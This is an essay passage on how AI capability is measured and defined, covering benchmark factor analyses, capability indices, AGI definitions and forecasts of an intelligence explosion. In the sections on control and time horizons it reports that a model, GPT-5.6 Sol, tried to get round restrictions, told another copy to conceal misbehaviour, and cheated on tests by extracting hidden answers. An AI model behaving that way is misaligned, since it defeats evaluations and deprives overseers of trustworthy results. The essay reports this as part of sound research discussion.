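According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Burnell and colleagues found eight dimensions this year in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. They relied partly on a common rule that keeps any dimension explaining more variance than an average single test. Krakauer mentions the standard complaint that this rule keeps too many dimensions, and with so many tests and so few models, several pass by chance alone. He used a stricter check, which compares the real table of scores with thousands of copies in which each column has been shuffled, and found evidence for only one dimension.

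Krakauer nevertheless argues that general ability in AI has peaked and is giving way to specialisation. On four of his benchmarks, the main dimension accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in scores among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained four models, which he acknowledges is too few to establish a second dimension.

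Krakauer also subtracted the main dimension from every score and found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative. He takes this as evidence of trade-offs, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself could have produced that result. His five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the main dimension, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The five remainders then add up to zero, and their correlations must average about −0.25 whether or not there are trade-offs. Krakauer's average is −0.24. Two pairs still correlated positively, hard mathematics with graduate-level science and school arithmetic with programming, and these may be more informative.

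The human categories don't fit AI systems neatly either. Ilić and Gignac expected their 12 tests to fall into four groups that psychologists use for people: reasoning with new problems, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. The model based on these groups failed, giving impossible negative values for some variances. Apart from the general factor, they found only one group, which combined the reading and knowledge tests.

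### Predicting a task from the others

A large factor doesn't guarantee useful predictions, so it is better to test the predictions directly. Kearns left out each of his 19 puzzles in turn and summarised every model's results on the other 18. He used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the missing puzzle to learn how scores on it related to the summaries, then predicted the top 20 per cent. For comparison, he made predictions from model size alone.

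For all 19 puzzles, predictions based on a model's results on the other puzzles were more accurate than predictions based on its size. The average squared error was 3.56 using size, 1.47 using the kind of summary that Ruan and colleagues recommend, and 1.16 using Kearns's own method, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance. So a model's results on some puzzles carry information about its results on others that its size doesn't, which Goodman would call projectibility within a limited range.

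Ruan and colleagues extrapolated further, using simple benchmarks to predict how well models would do as *agents*, programs that carry out a task over many steps. They accurately predicted GPT-4's performance from models weaker than GPT-3.5, but the prediction depended mostly on programming skill rather than general ability. In both studies, the researchers could also learn from models that had already attempted the new task, which isn't possible when no machine has attempted it.

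### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into one number for each model, because no single benchmark covers all models. Early models score close to zero on hard new benchmarks, and recent models get nearly everything right on old benchmarks, so developers stop reporting those scores.

Epoch gets round this in much the same way as chess organisations, which rate players who have never met through the opponents they share. It assumes that each model has one level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. The expected score is

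1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Epoch then finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores together. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, for example, a model at 150 should get 50 per cent, one at 160 about 73 per cent and one at 167 about 85 per cent.

Epoch's tables in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). The unit is conventional, like the degree Celsius, because Epoch chose the scale so that GPT-5 would score 150 and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would score 130. Astra's score therefore doesn't mean that it is 11 per cent more capable than GPT-5. A score can also change when the model doesn't, because Epoch fits all the values together. OpenAI's o1 is at 142.3 in one table and 142.7 in a later table.

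Nobody has to choose weights for the benchmarks by hand, but this does not fully answer Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because someone still chooses which benchmarks to include. Twenty tests of programming will skew the result towards programming. The index is also built on the assumption that one number per model is enough. If one model is better at programming and another at science, the formula treats the difference as error around each model's overall level. *One Capability or Many?* describes a 2025 project of this type that placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The success of such a scale shows that one number is a fair summary of the scores, as the factor analyses suggest, but the number may still miss differences that matter in a close comparison.

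*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) finds that the five best models on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, are within 1.3 percentage points of one another on that test but 9.1 points apart on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Relative to the overall trend, some developers' models are stronger at programming and others at scientific reasoning, and Google's have kept much the same balance from one release to the next. If an index gives two such models equal scores, a laboratory can't use it to decide which to buy.

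### Three systems and three tasks

An invented example illustrates the uses and limits of a total score. Three AI systems, Ash, Beech and Cedar, take tests of programming, science and long-term memory.

| System | Programming | Science | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| Beech | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Cedar | 85 | 75 | 55 |

With equal weights, Beech beats Ash by 60 to 56.7. If programming gets 60 per cent of the weight and the other two tests get 20 per cent each, Ash wins by 66 to 60. Ash wins whenever twice the weight on programming is greater than the weight on science plus twice the weight on memory. If every way of dividing the weight counts equally, that happens in exactly a third of cases. Cedar beats both under any positive weights because it has the highest score on every test.

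Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that neither Ash nor Beech is simply more intelligent, since a software company and a hospital could reasonably rank them differently. But Alexander is also right that we can rank Cedar first without an agreed scale.

Strict dominance becomes harder to achieve as the list of tasks grows. If a newer system has a 95 per cent chance of beating an older one on any given task, and the tasks are independent, it will win all of three tasks about 86 per cent of the time, but all of forty only 13 per cent of the time. Losing a single task would rule out dominance, even though nearly any sensible weighting would still put the newer system first. For real systems, it is more useful to report the share of plausible weightings under which one beats the other. Beech beats Ash under two thirds of them, which is a much weaker claim than simply saying that Beech has the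 higher average.

### A definition with ten parts

People who want to know whether AI has reached human level need a threshold as well as a ranking. The most detailed recent proposal is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its ten categories of ability come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the standard classification of human abilities, which psychologists derived from a century of correlations between people's test scores. Each category is worth 10 points, and an AI must score 100 to count as AGI.

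| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on the spot | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every row and better in some, so it would rank higher under any positive weights. The totals, however, depend on the weights. If storing memories had half the weight and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32 instead of 57. Hendrycks and his co-authors weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, but they warn that the total can mislead. A system with 90 points and no ability to store memories would have something like amnesia, which its users would notice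 every day.

The weights don't affect the threshold, because a system has to get full marks in all ten categories to reach 100. The threshold therefore depends on what full marks require in each category. Aguilera Briones complains that definitions of this type contain hidden choices about which people to compare with, on which tasks and under what conditions. A "well-educated adult" may be good at history and poor at mathematics, and a blind adult would lose the points for vision, though no one would doubt her general intelligence. So the standard is closer to an ideal composite of educated adults than to a typical educated adult.

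The categories are also open to question. They summarise which abilities go together in *people*, and Ilić and Gignac couldn't recover even four of them from language models. One could answer that the ten categories are meant as a checklist of what people can do, which doesn't need to match how abilities group together in a machine. That is a reasonable defence of the threshold, but a weaker defence of using the total to say how close a system is, since going from 57 to 67 points may take a month of engineering or an unknown number of years, depending on which abilities improve.

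Google DeepMind has moved away from a single total score. In 2023 its researchers proposed "Levels of AGI", which grades systems by depth and breadth of performance, and placed the language models of the time at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". Its newer framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026), lists ten abilities, including learning, attention, social cognition and *metacognition* (knowledge of one's own thinking). It proposes comparing a system's result for each ability with the distribution of results in a representative sample of adults. The resulting capability profile might show that a system outdoes 99 per cent of adults at reasoning but only 20 per cent at judging its own mistakes. To decide from such a profile whether a system is AGI, someone would have to set a minimum for its weakest ability.

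### One model, two scores

A dispute in September 2026 was about a different problem, namely what counts as the system taking the test. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's definition. It puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system must discover the rules and the aim. People can solve all of the environments. In March 2026 the best language model scored 0.5 per cent, and in July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent.

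On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each came from a different *harness*, the software that passes observations to a model, keeps a record of what has happened and carries out the model's moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's record of past events. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. A few days later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such claims, disputed that it was.

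*The Next Web* summed up the case against OpenAI in the headline "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model". That criticism is fair in a comparison of Astra with Claude Opus 5, which had no such harness. But customers buy the model and its software together. Krakauer argues that testing a model without its usual tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. On that view, the 99.9 per cent score better describes what OpenAI built.

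Both scores can be correct, because they describe different systems. Evidence that the extra software contained knowledge of these particular games would undermine the higher score, since Chollet's definition gives a system no credit for knowledge its developers built in. A list of likely rules would be much stronger evidence of this than a general method of keeping notes. Neither score shows whether Astra is AGI. Under Hendrycks's definition, for example, even a perfect score on unfamiliar games would leave hearing and most of general knowledge untested.

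### A contract that needed a definition

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of "AGI" precise enough for a contract, because under their original partnership Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as systems capable of generating at least $100 billion in profits. This test does not capture what people mean by intelligence, since an oil field can also generate such profits, but as a stipulated definition it had the advantage that accountants could check it.

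Aguilera Briones suggests asking who wrote a definition, who gains from each verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may revise the definition. The original clause did badly on these questions. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, and OpenAI had the right to decide. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. This improved the procedure but not the definition, because the experts would still have needed to know what to look for.

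OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how OpenAI's technology progresses, and Microsoft's licence runs until 2032. The payments therefore depend on dates and sums of money, and no longer on anyone's opinion about AGI. As in Yudkowsky's exercise of barring a word, the companies could do without the term "AGI" once they wrote down what they cared about.

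### Odd failures and isolated successes

Many arguments about whether a system is intelligent rely on a single striking result. In March 2026 a critic could have cited 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 as proof that language models can't cope with anything new, and in September an enthusiast could have cited 99.9 per cent as proof that they can cope with everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel advise against both inferences and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", with a mixture of strengths and weaknesses that no person has.

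Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but a program that had labelled it correctly now gets it wrong. Some critics concluded that such programs never grasped the categories, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions. People reliably misjudge the length of two lines with arrowheads on the ends, and nobody takes this as evidence that they lack general intelligence.

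The advice is sound for an unfamiliar type of system but too strict for one that resembles hundreds of others. If two tests correlate at 0.6 or 0.7 among language models, a new model's high score on one is some evidence that it will do well on the other, just as a child's vocabulary is some evidence about her arithmetic. The evidence is weaker if the developer trained the model specifically for the test it did well on, because the correlation came from models that mostly weren't trained that way. It is weaker still for abilities that the benchmarks leave out. A high score on twelve written tests is little evidence that a model can remember next week what it learned today, as GPT-5's zero for storing memories illustrates.

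A failure deserves a second look for similar reasons. If rewording the question makes the mistake disappear, the fault was probably in the question or the test harness. A mistake that recurs across many versions of the question reflects a real gap in ability, and testers can measure its extent by varying one feature of the task at a time. How much the gap matters depends on what the system is used for. A self-driving car that regularly fails to notice cyclists at dusk is unsafe, however well it does everything else.

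## Forecasting advanced AI without an agreed definition

The fifth step of the folk-concept objection is that forecasters of advanced AI need a scientific definition of intelligence, because they claim that machine intelligence will grow or overtake ours. A regulator doesn't need one to ban a car that fails to detect cyclists at dusk. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, complains that predictions of an AI catastrophe rest on intuitions about a word with no technical definition. He would rather start from computational complexity, the study of how many steps a problem takes to solve. But complexity limits people and machines alike, so we can't use it to predict which of them will do better. No known method quickly finds the shortest delivery route through hundreds of towns in every case, but logistics programs still find shorter routes than a human dispatcher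 does.

Whether a forecast needs the word depends on the forecast, and the one that seems to need it most is about sixty years old.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrongly expected the first such machine before 2000, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

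Good's definition does not require a scale of intelligence, because his machine beats every person at every intellectual activity. Nobody has to decide how much skill at chess should count relative to skill at translation.

The meaning of "intelligence" starts to matter when the machine designs "even better machines", because Good doesn't say what they are better at. For the process to continue, each machine has to be better than the last at designing machines, but its grasp of medicine or diplomacy could stay where the first machine's was. If we call all of these abilities "intelligence", we are likely to assume that they grow together, and Good gives no reason to think so. "Explosion" is also a claim about how much intelligence increases, which can't be worked out from a ranking of machines from worse to better.

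### Chalmers's version without the word

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) first states the argument in the usual way, defining superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He admits that comparing these two distances requires a measure of intelligence, not just a ranking.

He then removes the word. His second version needs only three assumptions:

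- There is some capacity, G, such that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems with G.
- People can create systems with more G than people have.
- Some capacity we care about, H, rises when G rises far enough.

For example, G might be programming ability and H some type of reasoning. If the assumptions hold and nothing intervenes, G will increase explosively and H will increase with it.

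Suppose that people have a G of 100 and can build a system with a G of 110. If the ability to build systems rises in proportion to G, that system can build one with 121, and the forty-ninth system in the line will have more than a hundred times the human level. Now suppose instead that the percentage gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. The line then never gets more than about 21 per cent above the human level. Chalmers calls the assumption of proportionate gains the *proportionality thesis*, and thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious threat to it.

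Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that growth assumptions like this one have too little support, and that Chalmers's defence of them fails. Two of his reasons are that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, and that the slowest step in a process limits the speed of the whole. If experiments take up a fifth of research time and cannot be shortened, even infinitely fast programming would make research only five times as fast. This is a serious objection to the forecast, but one can state and test it entirely in terms of programming and experiments, so it does not support the claim that the forecast is empty.

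Chalmers still relies on some measurement. His formal version assigns each system a positive number for G and compares the ratios between those numbers, and "10 per cent better at programming" means nothing until someone picks a unit. So the fifth step is partly right, because a forecast of explosive growth needs a defensible unit for one capacity, though not for intelligence as a whole.

### What the correlation has to be like

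Chalmers requires only a weak link between G and H, which he calls *loose tracking*. For any level of H, there must be some level of G above which every system in the line exceeds that level of H. The condition holds even if H rises by only one point each time G rises tenfold. It fails if H has a ceiling. Accuracy at forecasting elections may well have one, because elections depend partly on chance.

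The correlations between benchmarks in the last section are encouraging for Chalmers's argument, but they aren't direct evidence of loose tracking, because they describe differences among existing systems and loose tracking is about systems far beyond them. A correlation may not hold outside the range in which it was observed. Age and height correlate strongly among schoolchildren, for example, but adults don't keep getting taller.

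The correlations also depend on training with a broad mixture of text, and an AI system that designs its successors to be better at AI design might train them quite differently. The result could be what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant" AI, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe as superhuman in restricted applications and far worse than people at other tasks. A savant that was superhuman only at designing other savants would satisfy the assumptions about G, but we could infer nothing about H from it.

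Two points help Chalmers by making the condition easier to meet. The correlation only has to hold within some type of system whose members can keep building more of that type, not across all possible minds. G also only has to correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have H, not with H itself. For example, a programmer who knows no chemistry can still write software that predicts how molecules will fold. Chalmers's own example is that there is little reason to expect good designers to be happy, but they might be good at designing happy systems.

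The second point depends on someone wanting the chemistry software. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle in any case, since people or machines may decline to build the next system. He leaves open how strong the correlations are, though he suspects there will be enough of them to make an explosion interesting. That seems about right for 2010, and the later benchmark results somewhat support his suspicion for language models trained on broad text.

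### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think forecasters would do better to drop the word "intelligence". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and expect it to change the world slowly, as people learn to use it. They blame the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence for muddled thinking (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) and replace them with capability and power. Roughly, capability is how well a system performs tasks, and power is how much it can change its environment. A program that plans a city's budget better than any official is very capable, but it has no power over the budget if the council can ignore it.

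*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows why one might want to distinguish the two. Its author had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, and a friend asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. One could repair the definition by comparing people who start with the same resources, but that already separates what people can do from what their position lets them do.

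Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if power is separate from capability, people can let AI systems become more capable while limiting what they are allowed to do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They also think that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard.

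The distinction is sound, but it doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. Wealth and health are also different things, yet rich people tend to be healthier. Some capabilities, such as persuading officials, finding holes in computer security or making money, are ways of getting power. The question therefore has the same form as Chalmers's, which is whether power increases with capability when people are trying to prevent it.

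The nonprofit research group METR (2026) provided a little evidence about how easily AI can be controlled when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI told the group that the model had sometimes tried to get round restrictions and had sometimes instructed another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed, since this suggested that worse tendencies would also come to light. But it warned that if a later model showed far fewer of these faults, the model might have learned to evade detection. These findings hardly suggest that control is easy, though they aren't evidence that it has failed.

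*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by oliviahelens, calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. It also accuses them of moving from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies" and then to "AI is normal technology". Electricity also spread gradually, so a slow start is compatible with almost any outcome. But the accusation doesn't quite fit their argument, because their guide says that they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and that their economic and safety cases are largely separate. oliviahelens concedes much of the economic case and thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. The remaining disagreement is about control, and both sides can state it without using the word "intelligence".

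### Human ability, with or without tools

Narayanan and Kapoor also make two testable predictions. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Scott Alexander replied that evolution on the African savannah never selected people for accurate forecasting, so it would be surprising if human brains were close to the best possible at it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had misunderstood what they meant by human ability, which includes training, data and tools, even AI tools. On that view, a modern forecaster is far more able than her ancestors, though her brain is much the same. Both sides could be right, because an unaided brain could be easy to beat even if a well-equipped team is not. "Better than humans" is as unclear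 on this point as "more intelligent than humans", so avoiding the word "intelligent" doesn't guarantee a clear forecast.

Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This counts against a general expectation that people will keep up, but it doesn't settle the narrower prediction, because giving to charity isn't obviously against one's interests.

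### Hours of human work

Forecasting growth requires a measure with a unit, such as METR's *time horizon*. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is the human's working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

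The calculation fits a curve to the successes and failures. In a simple version, the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. Someone who needs reliability would therefore care more about the one-hour figure.

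Doubling a number of hours has a definite meaning, unlike doubling intelligence. But METR still has to decide which tasks to include, whose working time to use and what counts as success. The definition of success made a very large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

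| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend when it judged that the model wasn't significantly beyond the best existing ones. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

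METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2 hours 42 minutes, also had a wide interval, from 75 to 350 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, unusually, the scoring rule matters more than the statistical error.

The right rule for scoring a stolen answer depends on what one wants to forecast. A company that pays for working software has to count it as a failure. Someone who worries about AI systems escaping their restrictions may learn more from the theft than from an honest solution. A model that aims at a high score and finds the hidden tests has steered quite well in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense.

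If the trend continues, the differences between the table's figures affect forecasts of dates less than their size suggests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and later estimates are nearer four months. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half at four months each. A forecaster might ask when a model will succeed at half of all software tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. Starting from 11.3 hours, she would say early 2027, while either of the table's other figures would mean it has already happened. That disagreement is real but modest compared with the disagreements in surveys.

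A model's time horizon also differs from one field to another, even though it is measured in hours of human work in each. In 2025 METR compared several types of task and found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were dozens of times shorter than those for software problems.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. Some respondents estimated when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when there would be "full automation of labour", when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Both groups were to consider what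 was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

The aggregate forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, and an even chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

This is odd, because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every job, so full automation should come at the same time or earlier. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs on average. But the questions differed in other ways. The occupations group first considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and only the tasks group was told to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. Perhaps the occupations group gave later dates because the awkward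 parts of a surgeon's job are easier to imagine than those of "every task".

Both definitions are about machines outperforming human workers, and neither mentions a general factor or a scale of intelligence. They are as clear as such definitions get, but the dates experts forecast still shifted by 69 years, so a clear definition doesn't guarantee stable forecasts.

### Separating definitions from beliefs

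Forecasters who give different dates may mean different events or expect different things to happen. The simplest way to tell is to compare similar people given different wordings, where the wording explains the difference in dates, or people given the same wording, where their beliefs do. The AI Impacts survey also has an example of the second case. Its forecast for high-level machine intelligence had been 2060 a year earlier, and the definition hadn't changed, so the thirteen-year shift came from a change of mind, or at least a change in who replied.

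More recent forecasts use other definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts, and a group of "superforecasters" with unusually good records, about AGI. It counts AGI as having arrived when most of the panellists agree that an AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80 per cent chance that this will happen before 2100.

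Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, defines advanced AI by lists of tests. To count as "weakly general", a single system must pass a form of the Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and learn an old Atari game. The "first general AI system" must pass a longer and harder Turing test, answer questions in many academic subjects, solve difficult programming problems and assemble a model car from instructions.

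| Forecast | Event | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
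| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

The four-year gap between the Metaculus dates is mostly due to definitions, since much the same crowd answered both questions. The three-year gap between the institute's experts and its superforecasters reflects different beliefs. The gap between 2032 on Metaculus and 2050 among the experts reflects both, and nobody can tell how much of it is disagreement until the same people answer both questions. Matching dates can also mislead, as with the two forecasts of 2047 in the table, which different people made three years apart about different events.

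The experts' 2050 is also later than it looks. It is their median *if* AGI arrives before 2100, to which they give an 80 per cent chance. Half of 80 is 40, so they put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40 per cent, and an even chance comes some years later. (This is rough, because the two medians may come from different panellists.)

Both ways of deciding when the event has happened have drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we may not know whether anyone has built AGI even after the fact. A vote of panellists avoids this problem by making the date depend on their opinion, but if they raise their standards as machines improve, the date will move later without any difference in the machines themselves. The Metaculus lists avoid this, but someone has to run the tests. A forecaster who thinks a system could already pass them all might still give a later date because nobody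 has bought the model car that one of the tests requires.

### Forecasts that survive

Most of these forecasts can be restated without the word "intelligence", as Chalmers and Yudkowsky recommend for doubtful words. "By 2030 a model will succeed at half of all software tasks that take a skilled person a month" is clear once METR, or someone else, has fixed the tasks and decided how to handle cheating. "Machines will do every job better and more cheaply than people" is a claim of dominance, though the forecaster should specify whether the people have AI tools. Good's remark that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make becomes the claim that machines will be better than people at inventing everything, which is clear but may be false.

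A forecast of an explosion in programming ability also survives the objection, if there is a unit for measuring that ability and evidence that the gains don't shrink. Forecasters have to split an explosion in intelligence into separate claims about science, persuasion, war and so on, and each claim needs its own evidence that the ability will rise with programming. They may have that evidence, but they can't infer those claims from the word "intelligence" alone.

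The forecast "AI will be a thousand times as intelligent as people by 2045" can't be restated without the word "intelligent", because the number would then have nothing to measure. A forecaster might say she meant a thousand times as fast, which is a good forecast but a different one. The forecast of a machine as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a mouse has the same problem, unless someone explains how to compare the two distances.

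Some sceptical forecasts also can't be tested without an agreed definition, including any that no machine will ever be "truly" intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible", depending on the definition, but this is a forecast only under the definitions that make it impossible. Their prediction that AI won't beat well-equipped teams at forecasting elections is much more useful, because it could turn out to be wrong.
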